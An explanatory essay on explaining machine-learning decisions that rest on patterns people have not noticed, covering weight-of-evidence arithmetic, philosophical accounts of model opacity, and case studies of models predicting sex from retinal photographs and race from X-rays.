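# Explaining AI decisions that rest on patterns people have not noticed

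## Stated reasons and learned patterns

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives a rule, called a model, from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. The model may predict which patients will fall ill, which chess move wins or which word comes next, and often nobody can say what the rule is. It rests on *learned patterns*, which are statistical relationships between inputs and outcomes that it picked up from data. Experts may never have noticed some of these patterns. People who have to act on the output usually want a *stated reason*, which is a fact offered in words to support a decision and which others can check for themselves. Explaining an AI decision largely means getting from learned patterns to stated reasons, and this may not always be possible.

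Doctors in an emergency department may have to decide whether a patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which a severe lack of insulin makes the body break down fat and release large amounts of acidic ketones into the blood. *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes*, a 2024 consensus report, sets three criteria for the diagnosis. The patient must have a blood glucose of at least 11.1 mmol/l or a history of diabetes. Ketones must be high, which in a blood test means at least 3.0 mmol/l of the main ketone. The blood must also be too acidic, with a pH below 7.30 or a bicarbonate level below 18 mmol/l. Because all three criteria must be met, a patient with normal blood acidity does not qualify for the diagnosis, however high the glucose and ketones are.

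A colleague who doubts the conclusion knows which points to challenge. Some drugs, such as captopril, can cause a false positive on the urine test for ketones, so the colleague can ask for a direct blood measurement. The colleague can also challenge the criteria themselves. The experts behind the report lowered the glucose threshold from 13.9 mmol/l and accepted a history of diabetes as an alternative to meeting it, because patients arrive with a wide range of glucose levels, and about one in ten is below even the new threshold.

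Suppose a model has to assess the same patient from the hospital record alone, with no ketone or acidity result. One in ten such patients has the condition (the numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple). This patient's record contains eighty weak cues, such as a prescription refilled a few days late, a small drift in an old laboratory value, and the hour of arrival. Each cue is very slightly more common among patients with the condition than among those without it.

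### Odds and weight of evidence

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. An event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so a 10% chance is odds of 1/9. If 80 independent cues each multiply the odds by 1.05, together they multiply them by $1.05^{80}$, or about 50. This raises the odds from 1/9 to about 5.5, which is a probability of about 85%.

| Cues counted | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the condition |
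|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 12.4% |
| 45 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 79 | 47 | 84% |
| 80 | 50 | 85% |

If any one of the eighty cues is removed, the chance is still about 84%, so no single cue is "the reason". A critic would have to remove 35 cues to bring the chance down to even, and any 35 would do. This differs greatly from the three criteria, where one failure is enough.

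Multiplying eighty factors is awkward, so statisticians take logarithms and add them instead. The logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds is its *weight of evidence*. The statistician I. J. Good, who had been Alan Turing's assistant in wartime codebreaking, wrote that initial log-odds plus weight of evidence equals final log-odds. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) uses Turing's unit, the deciban, which is a tenth of a base-10 logarithm and multiplies the odds by about 5/4. A later survey, *Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985), gives the rule of thumb that a deciban is about the smallest weight human judgment can perceive. Each of the eighty cues weighs about a fifth of a deciban, but together they weigh 17, enough to raise the log-odds from −9.5 to +7.4. So a conclusion can be well supported even when each piece of evidence is too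 weak for a person to notice.

For comparison, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, give the example of a fever that doubles a patient's odds of having the flu. Such a fever raises the odds about as much as fourteen of the cues combined, and a doctor can mention it in a few words. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, they argue that people explain with a few simple parts and leave out all but the most relevant. That habit works badly for the eighty cues. An explanation that names five of them accounts for a move from 10% to 12.4%, while the model's output is 85%. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe a central tension between a concise explanation and an accurate one, and the eighty cues are a clear example of it.

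Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose adding up the weights of related inputs and reporting the total for each group. Eight groups of ten cues would each multiply the odds by about 1.6, which a person can take in. Grouping helps only if the cues in each group have something recognizable in common, such as being signs of missed medication.

The example makes two assumptions that also matter outside it. The first is that the cues are independent, both among patients with the condition and among those without it. Otherwise the weights don't add up this simply. If all eighty entries recorded the same underlying fact, they would count once, and the chance would be 10.4%. Real records fall between these extremes, so the weight of a cue depends on which other cues one has already counted, and there may be several correct answers to how much the late refill contributed. The second assumption is the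 starting chance. In a population where 1% have the condition, the same eighty cues give a chance of only 33%. An explanation that lists the evidence but omits the starting odds therefore leaves out an important part. The starting odds are easy to overlook, and some of the ten machine-learning practitioners whom Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed struggled with them.

### The same contrast in real hospital records

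Emergency doctors make a comparable decision when they choose whether to test a patient for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) trained a model on visits to a large hospital to predict whether such a test would find a blockage that doctors then treated. The model used 16,405 variables per patient, including past diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and the symptom noted on arrival. The researchers then checked it on tested patients whose records they had left out of training. Among the tenth of these patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% among the tenth with the highest.

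Mullainathan and Obermeyer also asked how complicated a rule the doctors seemed to follow. They built a series of simple models that add up weighted variables, each allowed more variables than the last. The model that best matched the doctors' decisions to test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. The extra information in the larger model helped predict the results but not whom the doctors tested. They infer that doctors use some good predictors reasonably well and neglect many others that are individually small but informative together. This is a real-world example of the eighty-cue situation.

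The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. When variables overlap, the procedure's choice of which to keep is somewhat arbitrary, so the 224 variables are not a reliable list of new warning signs. Doctors also had information that the model lacked. When the researchers added heart tracings (ECGs) for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients.

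### How training produces a pattern

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, gets such weights through training rather than from people setting them by hand. The input enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Its output feeds the following layer, and this continues until the last layer produces the network's output. The weights usually start random. During training, the program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the known answer and computes a measure of error called the loss. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. The program repeats this for many examples. Developers then test the model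 on cases not used in training.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) rightly distinguishes the transparent training procedure from the opaque trained model. Anyone with access can print out the weights, but no one can read a rule from them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how the network learned.

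A model's *internal representation* is the set of numbers it computes between input and output. These numbers encode *features*, which are properties of the input that the model uses, whether or not people have words for them. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) describes the standard picture for images, in which the first layer handles individual pixels, the next picks out lines and edges, and later layers pick out larger and more abstract arrangements. Although people already had a word for edges, a feature several layers later may combine hundreds of earlier ones in a way that matches no word.

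The eighty-cue example was a simple case because its cues had names and each had a fixed multiplier. Weld and Bansal discuss a real model of that sort, which judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up a weight for each word present. It may combine thousands of words, but anyone can look up a word's weight and work out how the result would change without that word. In a deep network, the effect of one input generally depends on the others. A late refill might raise the predicted risk for one patient and lower it for another, so no single table can list a fixed weight for each input.

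Training leaves these patterns unnamed because the loss measures only error. A feature that nobody can name lowers the loss as much as one with a medical name if both predict equally well. Developers often add a penalty for complexity, but usually to improve predictions on new cases, and any gain in readability is a side effect.

The usual measure of success also doesn't show what pattern a model has found. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A score above chance is evidence that a pattern exists in the data, but a model that relies on a ketone measurement could have the same AUROC as one that relies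 on eighty small details from hospital records.

### A difference of degree

Both people and machines can act on patterns they cannot state, and both can give reasons. People routinely do the former. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance* quotes the publisher Tim O'Reilly as saying that he doesn't know how he catches a ball either. In the heart-attack study, if a 49-variable rule best matches the doctors' choices, then "she had chest pain" is at most a small part of what led to those choices. Machines can also produce stated reasons. A language model, which generates text, can write out a chain of steps before its answer. A reader can check each step as they would check a colleague's, though the steps may not be what produced the answer.

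Decisions differ in how much of their basis someone has stated in words that others can check. In the ketoacidosis example, nearly all of it has been stated. The eighty cues could all be listed, but the list would be too long to be much use. With a deep network, very little of the basis may have been stated.

### How, what and why

Requests to "explain the decision" combine three questions: how the model computed its output, which features of the input made the difference, and why the relationship it learned holds in the world. An answer to one can leave the others unanswered. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reviews the several ways philosophers divide up the opacity of models.

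A model can be easy to understand without showing why something happens in the world. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation by placing two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moving any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind. Repeated moves produced a segregated board. A mild preference about neighbours clearly drives this result, but the model can't establish whether real neighbourhoods separate for the same reason. Researchers gathered some limited evidence that such preferences play a part, but only years later. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real phenomenon *link uncertainty*. She argues that it limits what people can learn about the world from a neural network more than the network's complexity does.

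The late refill raises the same problem. In the invented example, the "how" is a multiplication and the "what" is a list of eighty items. Both answers are complete, but they don't explain why late refills go with ketoacidosis. Patients might be running out of insulin, in which case a doctor has learned something worth acting on. Or the hospital's software might log refills late for patients who come in through the emergency entrance. That would be an *artefact*, a pattern that holds because of how someone collected the data. The multiplier would be 1.05 in both cases, though in the second only until the hospital changed its software.

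## Three obstacles to explaining a pattern

A pattern can be hard to explain for three reasons. A rule is *inscrutable* when it has too many interacting parts for a person to follow. A feature is *unnamed* when people have no word or concept for it. A rule is *nonintuitive* when people can read it but nobody can explain its connection with the outcome. For example, a late refill is easy to read and name, but perhaps nobody knows why it is associated with ketoacidosis.

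Each obstacle can occur without the other two. For example, a rule can be inscrutable without presenting either of the other obstacles. Suppose a bank decides on loans by asking twenty ordinary yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment, and its rule has a separate answer for every combination of replies. The rule is then a table with $2^{20}$ rows, which is more than a million. Any banker could say why each question matters for repayment, but nobody could follow the table, because the effect of a missed payment may depend on the other nineteen replies.

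Suppose a workshop has software that turns the sound of a wheel bearing into a single number and flags the bearing if the number is above a threshold. The rule is one comparison, and mechanics know that worn metal changes the sound. The only obstacle to explaining a flag is that the number doesn't track loudness, pitch or any other quality of sound that people have a word for.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) takes an example of a rule that is only nonintuitive from the law professor Paul Ohm. He predicted that marketers would know which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they usually eat at breakfast. Anyone could read such a rule, and shoes and fruit both have names, but the connection between them is a mystery.

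Selbst and Barocas also set aside two problems that people often confuse with these obstacles. A company may keep its model secret, or a reader may lack the training to understand the code. Both problems are older than machine learning, and disclosure or expert help can solve them. The three obstacles would remain even if an expert had full access to the model.

### What makes a rule hard to follow

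Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot inspect them in practice or make sense of them. Their test is whether a person can run the model in their head, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability. Simulation can be complete, where the person can work out the right output for any input, or partial, where they can work out only some relationships, such as what happens to a credit score when income rises. Selbst and Barocas admit that this is a thin notion of understanding, but they think any richer one would have to include it.

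Four mathematical properties affect how easy the simulation is:

- **Linearity.** In a linear model, each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount. Someone who knows the effect of one more year in a job can work out the effect of ten.
- **Monotonicity.** As the input rises, the output only ever moves in one direction, though the steps may differ in size.
- **Continuity.** A small change in the input makes a small change in the output, with no sudden jumps.
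- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of variables in the model. People can plot two or three, but with more it becomes hard to keep track of how they interact.

In 1980, the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a real credit-scoring system that shows what happens when the first three properties do not hold. It gave applicants points for how long they had lived at their current address.

| Time at present address | Points |
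|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | back to 39 |

Selbst and Barocas use this system to show that a lender must choose between a simple explanation that leaves something out and a complete one that would probably overwhelm the applicant. That is true of the system as a whole, but the address rule by itself takes only seconds to read. The puzzle is why somebody who moved in last month should be a better risk than somebody who has stayed for three years. So this rule is closer to nonintuitive, and it takes many such rules together to make a system inscrutable.

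American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and according to official guidance, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Taylor imagined a scoring system with eight factors and an applicant who falls one point short. A better result on any of the eight would have changed the decision, so each could equally be called the main reason. The eighty cues for ketoacidosis raised a similar difficulty, but this system has only eight factors and simply adds up their scores.

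Selbst and Barocas distinguish two kinds of explanation that laws require. An *outcome-based* explanation lists the facts that mattered in one decision, as American credit notices do. A *logic-based* explanation describes the rules that turn facts into decisions. An applicant who receives only an outcome-based explanation may learn that "length of residence" counted against them, but not that moving house would have raised their score.

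### Rules that people can read but not account for

Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" results from unintuitive and counterintuitive ones. They call a result *unintuitive* if people wouldn't expect it but easily understand it once somebody explains it, and *counterintuitive* if it is the opposite of what people expect. When a result is *nonintuitive*, people have no intuition to reason with. Few people, for example, have any expectation about breakfast fruit and shoes that the rule could contradict.

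Selbst and Barocas illustrate the difference with a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues studied, which predicted complications from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors could see that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia, and that the pattern arose because asthma patients watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and received faster treatment. Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the pattern had involved skin cancer instead. Doctors would have had no story to explain it and no good grounds for dismissing it as an artefact.

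Even when people can explain a pattern, their explanation may not be very informative, because they could have explained the opposite pattern just as convincingly. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues found that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture. This seems easy to explain, since wolves are more likely to live where there is snow. But Selbst and Barocas report that, while writing about the finding from memory, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

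In another of their examples, employees who installed a web browser that hadn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that installing a browser is a sign of an informed consumer. That may be right, but the correlation alone doesn't test that explanation.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that intuition works well on patterns that are plainly right or plainly wrong but fails on strange ones, where they think machine learning is most valuable. When intuition fails, people fall back on a default. The computer scientists in their examples would remove relationships that look obviously flawed and keep the strange ones, while the legal scholars would reject strange relationships unless somebody could justify them. Neither default shows whether a particular pattern is sound, so Selbst and Barocas want developers to document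 how they built a model.

Their point about intuition seems right, but they probably overstate how much of the value comes from strange patterns. They themselves note that credit models tend to use features obviously related to default, such as past payments. A model can also do better than people by adding up many weak cues that each make sense.

Even if the law required models to use causes instead of "mere correlation", as some critics want, people could still be left with rules they can't make sense of. Selbst and Barocas argue that causal rules need not be intuitive. What a person does may depend on mood, sleep, food and many other things, and careful experiments can find causal relationships as elaborate and unexpected as anything in a data set.

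But they go too far in saying that the only advantage of causal rules in such cases would be to make predictions more reliable. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three questions: what if I see x, what if I do x, and what if I had done x? Correlations are enough to answer only the first. If late refills lead to ketoacidosis because patients run out of insulin, reminding patients to refill on time should prevent some cases. If the hospital's software produced the pattern, reminders would have no effect. So a doctor can use a causal rule to decide what to do even if nobody finds the rule intuitive.

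### How a network learns and what it learned

In nearly all these cases the features had names. Selbst and Barocas mention features that have no equivalent in human thought, but only in a footnote, where they count them as a kind of inscrutability. They are less concerned about such features because experts usually choose the features in areas like credit. With images, sounds and particle collisions, a deep network may instead build its own features from raw measurements.

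The philosopher Florian Boge used this difference in 2022 to divide the opacity of deep networks into two dimensions. *H-opacity* concerns how a network changes in response to data, and *w-opacity* concerns what it learned, meaning which properties of the data account for its success.

How a model learned a pattern can be opaque even when the training procedure is public. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* compares training to a physical system that changes over time, with the current weights as its state. The comparison shows three sources of difficulty: small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, the updates feed back on one another, and the path the weights take depends on the training data. These are basic to how networks learn, so some of this opacity may be impossible to remove.

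For the "what", Boge uses a 2014 particle physics study by Baldi and colleagues. Detectors at a particle collider record fairly direct measurements, called low-level features, such as a particle's momentum at right angles to the beam. Physicists use these to calculate high-level features, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Baldi and colleagues used simulated collisions to compare deep networks with shallow networks and with boosted decision trees, which combine many small if-then rules. Each had to separate collisions that produced a new particle from ordinary background.

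With only the low-level features, the deep network outperformed the other methods. Adding the high-level features improved its performance only modestly, whereas the other methods depended heavily on them. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep network was discovering the insight contained in the high-level features on its own. The comparison shows that the network had extracted much of the same information, but not that any part of it calculated a mass. This case was also easier to explain than one in which a network succeeds through features nobody has thought of, because physicists already had names and formulas for the high-level features.

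Boge argues that researchers can study either dimension without the other. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed the information in a network's layers during training. They found that the layers first gained information about the desired output, then lost information about the input. Later work showed that this depends on which non-linear functions the network uses, but the result still concerns how some networks learn. The training examples were patterns of dots on a sphere, and what the dots stood for made no difference.

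Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek did the reverse, finding out what networks relied on without examining how they had changed during training. They trained networks to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated data, then reweighted the data so that one chosen quantity carried no information, and measured how much performance fell. In one version of the problem, removing the information about mass left the network unable to tell signal from background. In another, the network could still tell them apart to some extent until the researchers also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off.

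The two studies are good evidence that the questions are separate. But Chang and colleagues' method has an important limit, because researchers can remove only a quantity they already know how to calculate, and so must suspect a particular one before they start. The method can confirm that a network uses mass, but it can't identify a feature that nobody has a concept for.

Boge thinks w-opacity sets deep learning apart from simulations and other older scientific models. A climate simulation may be too complex for anyone to follow, but scientists start from ideas about the atmosphere and write them into the program. An algorithm that people designed therefore determines how the starting values lead to a given result. With a deep network, people decide what the inputs and outputs mean, but training sets the weights in between automatically, and people give those weights no meaning.

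### Is it only a matter of size?

Anders Søgaard, who works on language technology and philosophy, doubts that deep networks have a special kind of opacity. He instead calls a model *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its parameters came from the training data. People commonly say that other methods, including large combinations of simpler models, are inference-opaque too. Søgaard points out that if w-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must therefore differ subtly from inference-opacity. He calls Boge's definition of h-opacity very informal and doesn't try to establish how the two pairs of terms differ.

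To find the source of the opacity, he then takes a model that everyone agrees is transparent, gives it one property of deep networks, and checks whether it becomes opaque. He tests five properties this way.

| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Non-linearity | No | No |
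| Parameters with no set meaning | No | No |
| Training in small steps, where order matters | No | Yes |

Non-linearity fails the test because small non-linear rules can be easy to follow. One of Søgaard's examples puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. The effect of colour depends entirely on shape, but the rule is easy to apply. Selbst and Barocas claim only that non-linearity makes a model harder to follow, which is consistent with this example. The example suggests that non-linearity becomes a serious obstacle mainly in large models.

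Even a network with just two parameters can have training-opacity, because thousands of examples may have nudged each parameter and the final values may depend on the order of the examples. A person could understand exactly what such a network does without knowing how training led it to do that.

Søgaard's result about parameters with no set meaning matters most for Boge. Søgaard compares a hidden unit in a network to a quantity such as mass, which is the product of volume and density. He argues that a small decision tree that used mass would still be transparent, and that if a unit combines too many inputs for anyone to grasp, the problem is again size. He knows of no small model that is inference-opaque and proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that none exist.

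Søgaard makes a strong case that deep networks are not unique, since other large models raise the same difficulties. He is less convincing on unnamed features. A model's size explains why people can't follow its calculation, but it doesn't fully explain why they lack a concept for the result. Mass is a convenient example because people already know a great deal about it. Suppose a model instead used the product of two blood measurements that nobody had ever multiplied together. A doctor could easily calculate it and still not know what it measured. The model would be transparent by Søgaard's definition, but the doctor would lack the understanding that a word like "mass" provides.

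Boge (2024) comes closest to answering Søgaard, though he didn't write *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* as a reply. He concedes there that his argument may apply beyond deep networks, to any machine-learning system that combines complex learning with a sufficiently general kind of function. He thus gives up the claim that the problem is strictly unique to deep networks but keeps the worry about unnamed features.

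The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from its questioners. Researchers use the name for models that succeed through cues that won't hold up elsewhere. Boge is interested in the opposite case, in which a network relies on features that do hold up on new data but for which people have no concept. He calls the network's internal structures *functional concept proxies* rather than concepts, because they provide some of the abilities that concepts give people but fail in ways that concepts wouldn't.

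Boge's account of concepts also helps to separate unnamed features that people can recognise from those that nobody can. He treats a concept as a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others, even without language. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat may have concepts of both. Similarly, an experienced mechanic might recognise the sound of the failing bearing and reason about it without a word for it, in which case someone would only have to coin one. A new word by itself would achieve nothing if nobody could recognise the feature.

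### When naming a feature needs the missing theory

Scientists may also struggle to name what a model has found. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) discusses unsupervised models, which look for structure in data without labels from people. *Semantic opacity* occurs when scientists have to make theoretical assumptions about the domain they are using such a model to study in order to translate its output into scientific concepts. It is especially likely in exploratory research, where scientists have little theory to guide their experiments.

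An example from particle physics shows how this circularity arises. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It rebuilds unusual records less accurately than familiar ones, so a poor reconstruction marks a possible anomaly. In a benchmark, Farina and colleagues found that an autoencoder could still detect anomalous collisions when its training data contained some, as long as there weren't too many.

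Suppose such a network flags a group of real collisions. To identify them, physicists can compare the group with new particles that theorists have already proposed, or check whether they have misunderstood the ordinary background. Both approaches use existing physics, so if the collisions come from something it doesn't cover, physicists may find no name for it or may choose a wrong one that happens to fit.

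*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* argues that the usual techniques of explainable AI are poorly suited to this problem. A technique might show that the network responded to certain detector readings, but someone still has to identify what in nature produced them.

Boge (2022) similarly expects the gap between discovery and understanding to be widest when exploratory research with an unsupervised model leads to an unexpected discovery, and making sense of that discovery requires a radical change of concepts. Scientists have closed such gaps before. Michael Faraday introduced the idea of magnetic lines of force during exploratory experiments, but he needed about two decades to develop it fully. Semantic opacity may therefore delay an explanation for a long time without ruling one out.

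Facchini and Termine use "semantic opacity" more broadly, for any case in which the format of a model's information or inferences prevents people from giving them a suitable meaning. They distinguish it from "access opacity", limited access to how the system works, and "link opacity", missing information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the thing the model predicts. Semantic, access and link opacity correspond roughly to unnamed features, inscrutable rules and nonintuitive rules, although access opacity also includes secrecy. They argue that none of the three entails another but that one can cause another. For instance, if biologists can't tell what a feature represents, they will struggle to connect it with a mechanism in the cell.

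### Which remedy addresses which obstacle

Because the obstacles differ, a method that removes one may leave the others as they were.

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate the model with a smaller one | Inscrutable rule | Unnamed features, and whatever the approximation omits |
| Give each input a share of the credit for one decision (*feature attribution*) | Inscrutable rule, for that decision only | How the inputs combine, and what they jointly represent |
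| Find a formula, a word or a set of examples for a feature | Unnamed feature | Why the feature goes with the outcome |
| Run experiments or gather other evidence about the world | Nonintuitive rule | Any part of the model that nobody can yet read or name |
| Allow only features with an obvious connection to the outcome | Nonintuitive rule, by avoiding it | The loss of patterns that are strange but real |

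Shrinking a model helps to explain it only if the reduction is very large. Søgaard notes that developers can sometimes remove nineteen out of twenty parameters with only a small loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. Shrinking it further brings back the tension between a concise explanation and an accurate one.

Feature attribution gives a short answer, often one number per input, but it may not reveal what the network learned. If a network has combined hundreds of pixels into a feature, a map of which pixels mattered shows viewers where to look, but they have to guess what the network detected there. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, applies Boge's distinction to such methods and argues that many of them help explain the computation but leave the learned structure largely unexplained.

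Another popular remedy is a *counterfactual explanation*, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different decision. A loan applicant might learn that £2,000 more income would have been enough. This avoids the problem of inscrutability, since the applicant doesn't have to understand the model. Selbst and Barocas object that it helps people follow the rules without showing whether the rules are justified.

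A readable model does not satisfy everyone either. Facchini and Termine describe a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease. A computer scientist would call a decision tree transparent and a deep network opaque, but the two may be equally opaque to this biologist, because neither shows how the mutations cause the disease.

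## Relationships that models found and people had missed

Researchers have documented several cases in which a model detected something specialists had missed. Other people then tried to work out what it was, with mixed success.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors did not think that a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, showed whether the patient was a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, found that it does. They trained a deep network on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two groups of new people. One was 12,026 mostly white volunteers from UK Biobank, a British research project, and the other was 999 mostly Hispanic patients from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The network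 told the sexes apart with an AUROC of 0.97 in both groups.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the finding that a model could predict sex from retinal photographs. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) largely replicated it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with a model trained on 175,825 UK Biobank photographs. According to a review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model reached an AUROC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time, but only 78.6% of the time on photographs from elsewhere. So the signal is real, but some of what the model learned did not carry over to other photographs.

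To locate the signal, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that mattered most. Ophthalmologists then looked through 100 images without knowing which prediction each map was for. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the researchers had made these maps with smaller, weaker, separately trained networks. A *faithful explanation* identifies what produced a decision, so a map that is faithful to a smaller network may not be faithful to the one that scored 0.97.

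Later heat maps highlight other areas. Korot and colleagues' maps highlighted the fovea, the small pit that provides sharp central vision. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that, in patients with diabetic eye disease, the maps emphasised the central retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. These differences mean either that sex affects many parts of the retina or that heat maps are a poor guide to where its effects are.

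Two groups have made more progress by measuring the retina directly. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 measurements, such as the angles of the main vessels and the colour around the optic disc, in a simple weighted formula that identified sex correctly in 80.4% of people over 40. In earlier work with such formulas, the group found that women tend to have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc.

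Yamashita and colleagues contrast their 80.4% with an accuracy of 97% for AI and call the features behind the AI's predictions elusive. But the 97% was an AUROC of 0.97, which is not the share of correct answers. Korot and colleagues' 86.5% is a fairer comparison, so the 42 measurements probably capture more of the signal than Yamashita and colleagues suggest, although the two studies involved different populations.

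In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a neural network to find nine possible differences between male and female retinas, and confirmed five on new data. A conference abstract, *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, lists the five. In men, the vessel network was longer, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for the new features. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling male from female retinas, and afterwards they did much better.

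Part of a previously unnamed feature now has a name, but it is still unclear why the differences exist. Yamashita and colleagues suspect sex hormones, because their formula worked better on children of about 11 than on children of about 8, but they have not tested this directly.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treated as a social category, not a biological one. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including those from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

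The researchers then tried to find out how. They took the obvious candidates and checked how well each predicted race without the image.

| Information used | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age (the mammogram itself gives 0.81) | 0.61 |

The researchers also degraded the images. Removing the information about bone density made almost no difference, and neither did cutting out any one of nine squares. In most cases, the networks performed nearly as well with only a single square. When the researchers filtered out everything but fine texture, the networks still worked well on images in which people could no longer make out any anatomy. Even with X-rays shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, the networks did slightly better than chance.

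Gichoya and colleagues write in their summary that the networks do not rely on proxies for race. Their evidence is weaker than that, and they later allow that a combination of proxies could be partly responsible. Many weak cues can add up, as they did for ketoacidosis. If $n$ independent cues each have an AUROC of $a$ and follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, their combined AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\Phi^{-1}(a))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 170 cues as weak as body-mass index would then be enough to reach 0.95, and the researchers tested only a handful. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race from much simpler records, using vital signs alone.

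Later work suggests that models identify race at least partly from the way hospitals take images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarizes several studies of chest X-rays. In one, a model could identify race from the number of pixels in each shade of grey, with no information about their positions. Another found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, contribute a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, concludes that the models' success comes largely from non-biological factors.

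Studies of other kinds of heart and chest imaging have found similar results. In MRI scans of the heart, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traces most of the signal for race to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin, and to flaws in the image. Models that predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart also worked at other institutions, but models that predicted race did not. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

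Differences in equipment can't fully explain the X-ray results, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks still performed well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. Follow-up studies over four years have identified contributing cues but not how much each one contributes.

Several groups have tried to remove the signal instead. *Drop the shortcuts* describes a way to alter chest X-rays and brain scans during training and testing to disguise demographic information. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses an image generator to make X-rays resemble those of another racial group. A classifier that had scored above 0.96 on real images fell to nearly 0.5 on the converted ones. The researchers did not retrain the classifier, so their result shows only that the generator disrupted the cues this classifier used. A new classifier trained on the converted images might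 find others.

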